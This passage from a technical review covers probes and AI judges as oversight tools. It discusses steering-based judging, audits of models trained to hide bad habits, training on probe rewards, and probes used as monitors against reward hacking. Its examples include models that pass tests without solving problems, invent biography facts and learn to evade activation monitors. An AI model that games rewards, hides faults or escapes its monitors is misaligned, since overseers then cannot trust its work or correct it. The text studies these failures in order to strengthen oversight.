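One question was whether a "growth mindset" is the key to professional success. The dishonest reply cited a survey by a made-up institute in which 92% of experts called it crucial. GPT-4.1 nano scored this reply 2 for manipulation when judging it alone and 7 when judging it beside the steered alternative, which said that no single factor guarantees success. The honest reply's score rose only from 1 to 2.

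Most replies came from Gemma 2 2B. The main dataset has 40 questions for each of 13 kinds of manipulation, such as false credentials, invented scarcity and promotion of AI services. Eshuijs and colleagues dropped four kinds for which the provoked replies weren't reliably worse. For the other nine, human annotators rated the provoked reply as more manipulative than the honest one in 92% of cases, and more so than the steered one in 89%, though they often disagreed about individual replies. A second dataset has comments on 300 poems and uses the sentence "I really like this poem" to provoke flattery.

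The next table shows how well the scores separated provoked from honest replies, as AUCs.

| Judge | Dataset | Reply alone | With steered alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Manipulation | 0.813 | 0.730 |
| GPT-4.1 | Manipulation | 0.846 | 0.911 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Flattery | 0.709 | 0.848 |
| GPT-4.1 | Flattery | 0.957 | 0.907 |

JUSSA raised the average AUC across the kinds of manipulation from 0.893 to 0.946 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.859 to 0.929 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each category, both judges gained most on the same kind of manipulation: false credentials among the misleading claims, promotion of AI among the skewed presentations, and invented scarcity among the forms of emotional pressure.

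JUSSA hurt the weakest judge on manipulation, and it hurt GPT-4.1 on flattery, which GPT-4.1 already detected well. On the 65 manipulation pairs that GPT-4.1 had failed to rank correctly without JUSSA, the AUC rose from 0.485 to 0.815, while on the other 295 it barely changed. Part of the gain on the 65 pairs is expected, because results on pairs selected for failure usually improve on a second attempt. For GPT-4.1 nano, the AUC on the pairs it had ranked correctly fell from 0.980 to 0.785.

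The quality of the alternative reply matters. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an ordinary second reply lowered the AUC on manipulation from 0.846 to 0.778. A reply written with an added request to be objective and honest raised it from 0.846 to 0.876, and a steered reply raised it to 0.911. The request achieved nearly half of steering's gain without access to activations. The method also worked with replies from Llama 3.1 8B, raising the AUC from 0.832 to 0.892.

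The vector may partly promote the style of honest replies. Steered replies contained statements such as "I am an AI" much more often than the honest originals did, and provoked replies never contained them. A judge could therefore learn to look for missing disclaimers. Instructions in the prompt also provoked the dishonesty, so these tests don't show that the vector would expose a model that is dishonest without such instructions.

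### Honesty steering in audits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on models trained to hide a bad habit, such as deferring to users who are wrong. An AI investigator questioned each model and tried to name the habit. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, but in only 22.3% when it could also see honesty-steered replies. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

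More selective steering seems to avoid much of this problem. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measure how far each token's activations lie along an honesty direction v of length 1. They leave the token alone unless the value is below a threshold m, and otherwise move it to a target s:

h′ = h + (s − h·v)·v, if h·v < m

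This is a form of conditional steering, like the method in "Judging logical validity when the conclusion is believable". The investigator found the hidden habit in about 80–90% of runs with it, compared with the roughly 40% that Herbster and colleagues give for the original tool. They report this for models that had learned their habit from documents describing it, which are easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues had reached 83–87% on the same kinds of model without using activations, by having another model write many openings for the audited model to continue.

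*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) also uses steering for audits, and reports bias that tests of inputs and outputs missed.

### Access and damage

Steering against self-preference requires access to the judge's activations and a set of verdicts labelled as justified or unjustified. JUSSA requires one training example and access to the activations of the model being judged. The judge can be a closed model such as Claude, but an outside auditor couldn't use JUSSA on replies from a closed model.

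Steering a judge directly can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that JUSSA is safer because ineffective steering leaves the original assessment unchanged. Their results only partly support this, since a poor alternative answer made GPT-4.1 less accurate and even steered alternatives misled GPT-4.1 nano.

The damage from self-preference steering is easy to miss because the judge votes for its own answers less often whether its verdicts are improving or getting worse. To detect the damage, an overseer needs human labels for a set of verdicts that includes many cases where the judge's own answer deserved to win, and needs to report separately how often steering makes the verdict wrong in those cases.

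Errors introduced by JUSSA are easier to inspect because the steered reply is ordinary text, so a person can check whether the fault the judge found is really in the original. The overseer can also have the judge score each original reply without the steered one, then review the replies whose scores change most. This is especially worthwhile with a weak judge, or on a task the judge already does well.

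## Training a model on a probe's score

The probes discussed so far scored existing text, but a developer can also use a probe's score as a reward to train a model to write answers the probe rates highly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If the probe overrates some kind of bad answer, that kind gets higher rewards and becomes more common, so training in effect searches for the probe's errors.

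A probe can be very accurate on existing text and still fail in this way. The usual training objective is the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best possible result under this objective is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose 99% of a model's answers deserve the 0.80 the probe gives them, and the other 1% are bad answers that it scores at 0.95. Training with β = 0.05 raises the share of bad answers from 1% to 17%, and training with β = 0.02 raises it to 95%. The probe would still be wrong about only 1% of answers written before the training.

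Preference training on probe-made labels (see "Judges that prefer the longer or the first answer") is less prone to this problem, because the answers and labels stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, and the probe has to score text unlike its training data.

### Two ways to raise the score

A model can raise its score by changing its text or by changing the activations that the probe reads. If the probe f reads the model in training, then

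score = f(h_θ(text))

where θ stands for the model's weights. Training changes θ, and with it both the text the model writes and the activations it computes for any given text. The same sentence can therefore get a higher score without a single changed word. Models trained against a reader of their own activations may learn to escape it.

A frozen copy of the original model closes this route. The copy reads each answer, and the probe scores the copy's activations:

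score = f(h₀(text))

The score now depends only on the text, so an answer gets the same score throughout training. But freezing doesn't correct the probe's errors, and the model can still learn to write whatever the probe overrates. Truth probes, for example, lose accuracy when the wording of a statement changes (see "Factual questions, common misconceptions and reworded statements"), and here the model being trained chooses the wording.

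With a frozen copy, an overseer can also tell the two routes apart:

drift = f(h_θ(text)) − f(h₀(text))

Drift far from zero means the activations have changed in a way that affects the probe. If the drift is near zero but bad answers still score well, the problem is in the text.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy to train Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers and to correct those it did make. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions four times each, on subjects such as law, medicine and history. An outside grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about 5 million claims and checked each twice with web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided. Gemma then tried to correct or retract the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded these attempts too.

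From Gemini's labels, the researchers trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

- The localization probe finds where each claim begins and ends.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding a new one.
- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right part of the claim.

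All four probes are small neural networks, not linear probes. During training, Gemma wrote an answer, and the frozen base model read it. When the classification probe gave at least a 0.7 probability that a claim was false, Gemma received the claim again in a separate conversation, where it chose to maintain, correct or retract the claim and wrote a short continuation. The frozen model then read the continuation, and the correction or retraction probe scored it.

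The frozen model also judged the continuation as text. Illegible or badly formatted attempts earned −0.2. Vague attempts earned 0, as did those that did something other than what Gemma had announced. The others earned

correction reward = p(fixed)

retraction reward = 0.65 × (p(retracted) − λ)

The researchers kept both p(fixed) and the bracket between 0.1 and 0.95, and limited insufficiently specific corrections to 0.65. Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so λ makes them less attractive whenever they exceed 40% of the attempts:

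new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

For example, with λ = 0.3, a correction with a probability of 0.8 earns 0.8, while a retraction with the same probability earns 0.65 × 0.5, or about 0.33.

### Where the 58% comes from

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, by Gemini's count. The table shows the average number of false claims per answer, computed from the published results of three training runs.

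| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without corrections | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, with corrections placed in its answer | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting the claims it repaired | 7.4 | 13 |

Only 10 of the 58 points come from the model making fewer false claims by itself. The largest part comes from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma writes it. After "actually, let me check that" appears in the answer, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of it. The share of claims that are false drops from 25% to 16%, while the number of claims per answer drops only from 63 to 59, so making fewer claims explains little of the effect.

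Much of this reduction doesn't require training on the probes' scores. With the same probes and corrections, the untrained model made about 31% fewer false claims, so the reward training added about 27 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded corrections and retractions gave a total reduction of 39%, although Prasad and colleagues ran that comparison only once.

The last 13 points include retractions, which count as repairs. In the full system, the probes caught 56% of the remaining false claims. Gemma corrected 22% of the caught claims, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Removing a false claim helps the reader, but the reader usually doesn't get the true one in its place.

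To compare the probes with Gemma's stated ratings, the researchers had the untrained Gemma write 256 attempts for each flagged claim and chose one either by the probes' scores or by Gemma's own rating from 1 to 10. A single attempt succeeded 17% of the time. Choosing by Gemma's ratings raised this to 22%, and choosing by the probes raised it to 34%. The gap between a model's internal signals and its stated verdicts therefore matters for rewards too. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model produce more false claims. The comparison between probes and ratings is uneven, though, because the probes had learned from hundreds of thousands of graded attempts and the ratings used none.

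The probes were also cheap to run. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with at least $344,000 for Gemini's web searches. The $3,800 excludes labelling the probes' data, which would cost roughly $60,000 at the same search price and with one search per request. Even with labelling included, the probes would cost about a fifth as much as the searches for a single run, and the saving grows if a developer reuses them.

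### Where the reward went wrong

When the probe wrongly flags a true claim, the trained model almost never leaves the claim alone. The next table shows what happened to flagged claims during training, with one attempt per claim and no corrections placed in the answer.

| Training step | False claims corrected | False claims retracted | True claims left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
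| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 0.3% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% |

The reward rules explain the last column. An attempt that maintains a claim can't earn more than zero, so the model learned to change every claim it was shown. About 15% of the flags were wrong, so the model damaged nearly one true claim per answer. The 58% already accounts for this damage, but a user might mind losing a true claim more than keeping a false one. An obvious remedy would be to train on both correctly and wrongly flagged claims and reward the model for maintaining the true ones.

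The table also shows the model taking an easier route to the reward. By step 60 it had almost stopped making successful corrections, but it successfully retracted half the false claims. Retractions then fell sharply and corrections rose, probably because λ had grown. A probe for good retractions can't show that the model is retracting too often, so training needed a separate rule for the mix of actions.

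A third fault appeared in about 3% of the answers with inserted corrections. When an early correction wrongly rejected the question's premise, the model kept contradicting itself. One answer continued to discuss the real court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* but included repeated claims never to have heard of it.

There is little evidence that Gemma learned to raise the reward probes' scores without improving its attempts. By Gemini's grading, the share of flagged false claims that Gemma repaired rose from 17% to 52% during training, so a higher score generally meant a better attempt. The reward probes also selected equally good attempts when run on the trained model instead of the frozen one. But Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results. If Gemma had learned to write wrong corrections that Gemini marks as right, both the probes and the evaluation could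 have missed it. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. They also warn that longer training might make evading the probes easier than behaving well.

### When an accurate probe gives a useless reward

A reward also has to distinguish between the answers a model currently writes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained models to write practice problems for another model, the solver. They wanted problems that were neither too easy nor too hard, which they defined as those the solver gets right in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver on every new problem is slow, so they trained a probe on a frozen copy of the problem-writing model to predict whether a problem would fall in this range.

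Accuracy on held-out problems turned out to be a poor guide to which probe would work. Training compares the problems within a group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If a probe gives four problems a score of 0.9 each, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even if all four scores are right. Wolf and colleagues therefore also measured the variance of the reward on problems from the untrained model. This measure includes the fixed penalty for invalid problems, so it can be high even when the probe hardly distinguishes between the valid ones. Computing it separately for valid problems would help an overseer.

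With a single probe, the generated problems also drifted towards one topic. The researchers countered this by training several probes and using the lowest of their scores:

reward = min(score₁, score₂, …, score_k)

If three probes score a problem at 2.1, 1.8 and −0.5, the reward is the lowest score, −0.5, rather than the average, 1.1. A problem that exploits one probe's error earns no extra reward unless the other probes make the same error. Using the lowest score reduced the concentration on one topic and still raised the share of useful problems by 86% relative to the untrained model. It can't correct errors that all the probes share, and probes trained on the same labels and the same frozen model are likely to share many.

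The results are solid because the researchers measured them by running the real solver on new problems, not by using the probe's score. For a 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of useful programming problems rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, and for a 7-billion-parameter solver it rose from 5.3% to 12.6%. When the task was to plant bugs in real software, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6% on projects not used in training, though this was a single run. About 80% of the problems were still too easy, too hard or invalid, so training on the probe's score made useful problems more likely but far from guaranteed.

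### Probes as monitors against reward hacking

In both studies the probe supplied the main reward, but a probe can also be used to monitor for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B with three flawed rewards. One let programs pass their tests without solving the problem, one gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and one rewarded detail in biographies so heavily that the model invented facts. The probes were applied to the model being trained rather than to a frozen copy, because this takes less compute and is closer to how a large developer would use them.

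The simplest probes did badly. When the researchers averaged the activations over the whole response, or read only the last token, the score depended strongly on the length of the response, and the probes failed as responses grew longer during training. Attention pooling made the probes less sensitive to length. It learns which tokens matter and gives them more weight:

response score = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_n·s_n, with weights that add up to 1

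where s₁ to s_n are scores for the individual tokens. If 20 telling tokens sit in a response of 100, they make up a fifth of a plain average, but only a twentieth if the response grows to 400. Learned weights can keep their contribution large. Most of the judge probes in the earlier sections read a single token near the verdict, so nobody should assume that they would survive this kind of training.

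Even with attention pooling, a simple penalty for flagged programs failed in most runs. The rewards show why. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a flag cost 3. Let s be the share of problems the model can solve honestly, q the share of hacks that the monitor catches and f the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags. Then

average reward for hacking = 3.5 − 3q

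average reward for honest attempts = 0.5 + 3s − 3f

Hacking is less rewarding only if

q − f > 1 − s

The model solved about 35% of the problems when hacking began to rise sharply, so q − f had to exceed 0.65. On held-out examples, the original probe caught 51% of the hacks and flagged about 10% of the honest attempts, a difference of only 0.41, so it was too weak even before the model was trained against it. A probe trained on examples of this particular hack caught 92% and wrongly flagged about 6%, a difference of about 0.86, which is enough.

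The formula may also explain why easier problems helped. If the model can solve half of them, q − f only has to exceed 0.5. Without a monitor, the model ended up hacking in every run on the hard problems and in 60% of runs on the easy ones.

To separate accuracy from exploitability, the researchers simulated monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy suppressed hacking better than real monitors that had seemed about as accurate before training. Real monitors' errors follow patterns that training can exploit, while random errors don't. When an AI judge served as the monitor, training raised the share of hacked programs with an explanation after the code from 5% to 29%. These explanations are another surface cue that affects the judge, which was slightly more likely to miss hacks that had them.

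Some uses of the monitors worked clearly better than others:

- **Dropping flagged responses** from the training, instead of penalizing them, removed all drift in the probe's readings. Some runs still hacked through text that the probe misjudged. With AI judges, dropping responses brought no benefit over penalties.
- **Stronger penalties** suppressed hacking better but carried a greater risk of evasion. With the strongest penalty in proportion to the monitor's score, 40% of the runs broke down and gave almost only wrong answers.
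- **A probe trained on the specific hack** stopped it almost completely. On new orderings of the training data, however, the probe's readings drifted by −0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as those of the original probe.
- **More capable judges** lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had looked similar before it.

Wong and colleagues then lowered the threshold and used easier problems for both kinds of monitor. They also dropped responses when using probes and switched to a stronger judge when using judge monitors. In the medical task, the improved probe reduced hacking by 22 percentage points and the improved judge by 23, which brought hacking down to the level of training without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

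That last result seems to contradict Prasad and colleagues, who also used probes against false claims, but their probes were much better at recognizing them. They reached an AUC of 0.94 after training on millions of labels for the same model and the same kind of question. The biography probe came from an existing dataset, had an AUC of 0.68, and caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training. The reward in the biography study also favored invented detail, whereas Prasad and colleagues rewarded only fixing mistakes. A probe that is good enough to support a reward for accuracy may still be too weak to offset a reward that encourages false claims.

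### A sense of correctness that outlasts correct answers

A model trained on a flawed reward may still be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests and checked its programs against a complete set. The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the incomplete tests rose to 86%.

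At each stage, the researchers asked the model whether a fixed set of programs were correct, whether the tests would accept them and why. Its ability to assess correctness passed their threshold at about step 27, before sustained hacking began at about step 164. As the model wrote more programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones, the share of its reasoning about such programs that admitted the failure rose from 11% at step 40 to 74% at step 200.

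The activations show a similar signal. A direction for correctness assessment had an AUC of 0.86 and appeared slightly earlier than the change in the model's answers. Its labels came from two AI judges' scores of the model's stated assessments, not from test results, so the direction predicts what the model will say about a program. It is not known whether the direction could correct a wrong assessment.

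Switching to the complete tests reduced hacking from 40% to 6% of programs within 20 steps, and later to 3%. The model's answers to the questions hardly changed, and when the researchers restored the incomplete tests, sustained hacking returned after 22 steps instead of 164. The low hacking rate under the complete tests therefore didn't show that the model had lost the ability to exploit incomplete ones. High scores on the questions also predicted later hacking. Among models that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later.

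When Beigi and colleagues removed the directions for assessing correctness, predicting the tests and reasoning about exploits, hacking fell by 26 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary coding tasks fell only from 61% to 59%, but plain failures on the training task increased, so the researchers don't present this as a fix.

### Judges that change along with the model

Freezing the judge also matters when a model is trained on stated verdicts instead of a probe's score. In self-rewarding training, one model writes several answers, judges them and learns from its own preferences, so each update also changes the judge. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that this training can collapse quickly. After three rounds of safety training, the share of good answers from Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4% with unaltered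 prompts, to 39.9% when the prompts were reordered, and to 32.1% when short texts were added to them. Larger models remained stable with unaltered prompts.

The researchers measured how often the model's verdicts agreed with those of an outside judge, GPT-5, on the model's current answers:

fidelity = average of (1 − |outside verdict − own verdict|)

They then flipped some of the verdicts to set the starting fidelity of Llama 3.1 8B. At 84.8% fidelity and above, training improved the answers. At about 81% it had almost no effect, and at 72.1% it made them worse by 13.3 points. The threshold was different for the smaller Llama, so 85% isn't a safe minimum for every model.

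To measure how much damage the changing judge caused, Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen one. When starting fidelity was 72.1%, quality fell by a further 12.8 points after the shared first update with the changing judge and by 0.1 points with the frozen judge. When starting fidelity was 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points. A frozen judge keeps making the same errors, but those errors don't make its later judgments worse.

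Freezing is not a complete defence. When Qwen2.5 7B trained on the prompts its judge was worst at, the share of good answers still fell from 86.6% to 79.4% with a frozen judge. The researchers' own method did slightly better, at 81.7%. It keeps one shared model but weakens the part of each update that would change its verdicts on 16 test answers:

g′ = g − 0.5·(part of g that changes those verdicts)

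where g is the planned update. This resembles ablation, but it acts on changes to the weights instead of on the activations. It is less useful if the judge was poor to begin with, since it then protects bad verdicts.

### Using probes in training or only for evaluation

The first reason to train on probes is the lack of better rewards. Nobody can check millions of factual claims by hand, and a strong grader with web search is expensive. Training can still affect a quality like factual accuracy when the reward omits it, as the invented biographies show. An AI judge's verdict is the usual substitute, but it has exploitable errors of its own, and it ranked Gemma's attempted corrections much less accurately than the probes did. Both studies with a frozen reader produced improvements according to checks that didn't use the probe.

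The case for keeping probes out of training is that a probe becomes weaker evidence of a good answer once a model has been trained on its score, because a good score may then show only that the model has learned to satisfy the probe. This matters most for rare and serious faults, where an overseer has few other signs. The coding models that stopped hacking under the complete tests still showed, when asked, that they knew how to exploit the incomplete ones. If a developer had also trained away the sign of that knowledge, the models might have looked safer than they were.

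Keeping a second monitor in reserve only partly solves this. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%, because much the same text misled them. A reserve probe on the same frozen model, trained on the same labels, would probably lose accuracy in a similar way. Real solver attempts, complete tests and human checks are better reserves because they don't depend on how an answer reads to a language model.

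Which side is right depends largely on whether such a check exists for at least a sample of the answers. If it does, a developer can use a probe on a frozen copy of the model for most of the training, and periodically have people or tests label a few hundred of the model's newest answers. If the probe's score keeps rising but the labelled quality doesn't improve, it is time to stop and retrain the probe. Without such a check, nobody could tell from the probe's score whether training had worked, and the probe is more useful as a monitor that the model has never trained against.
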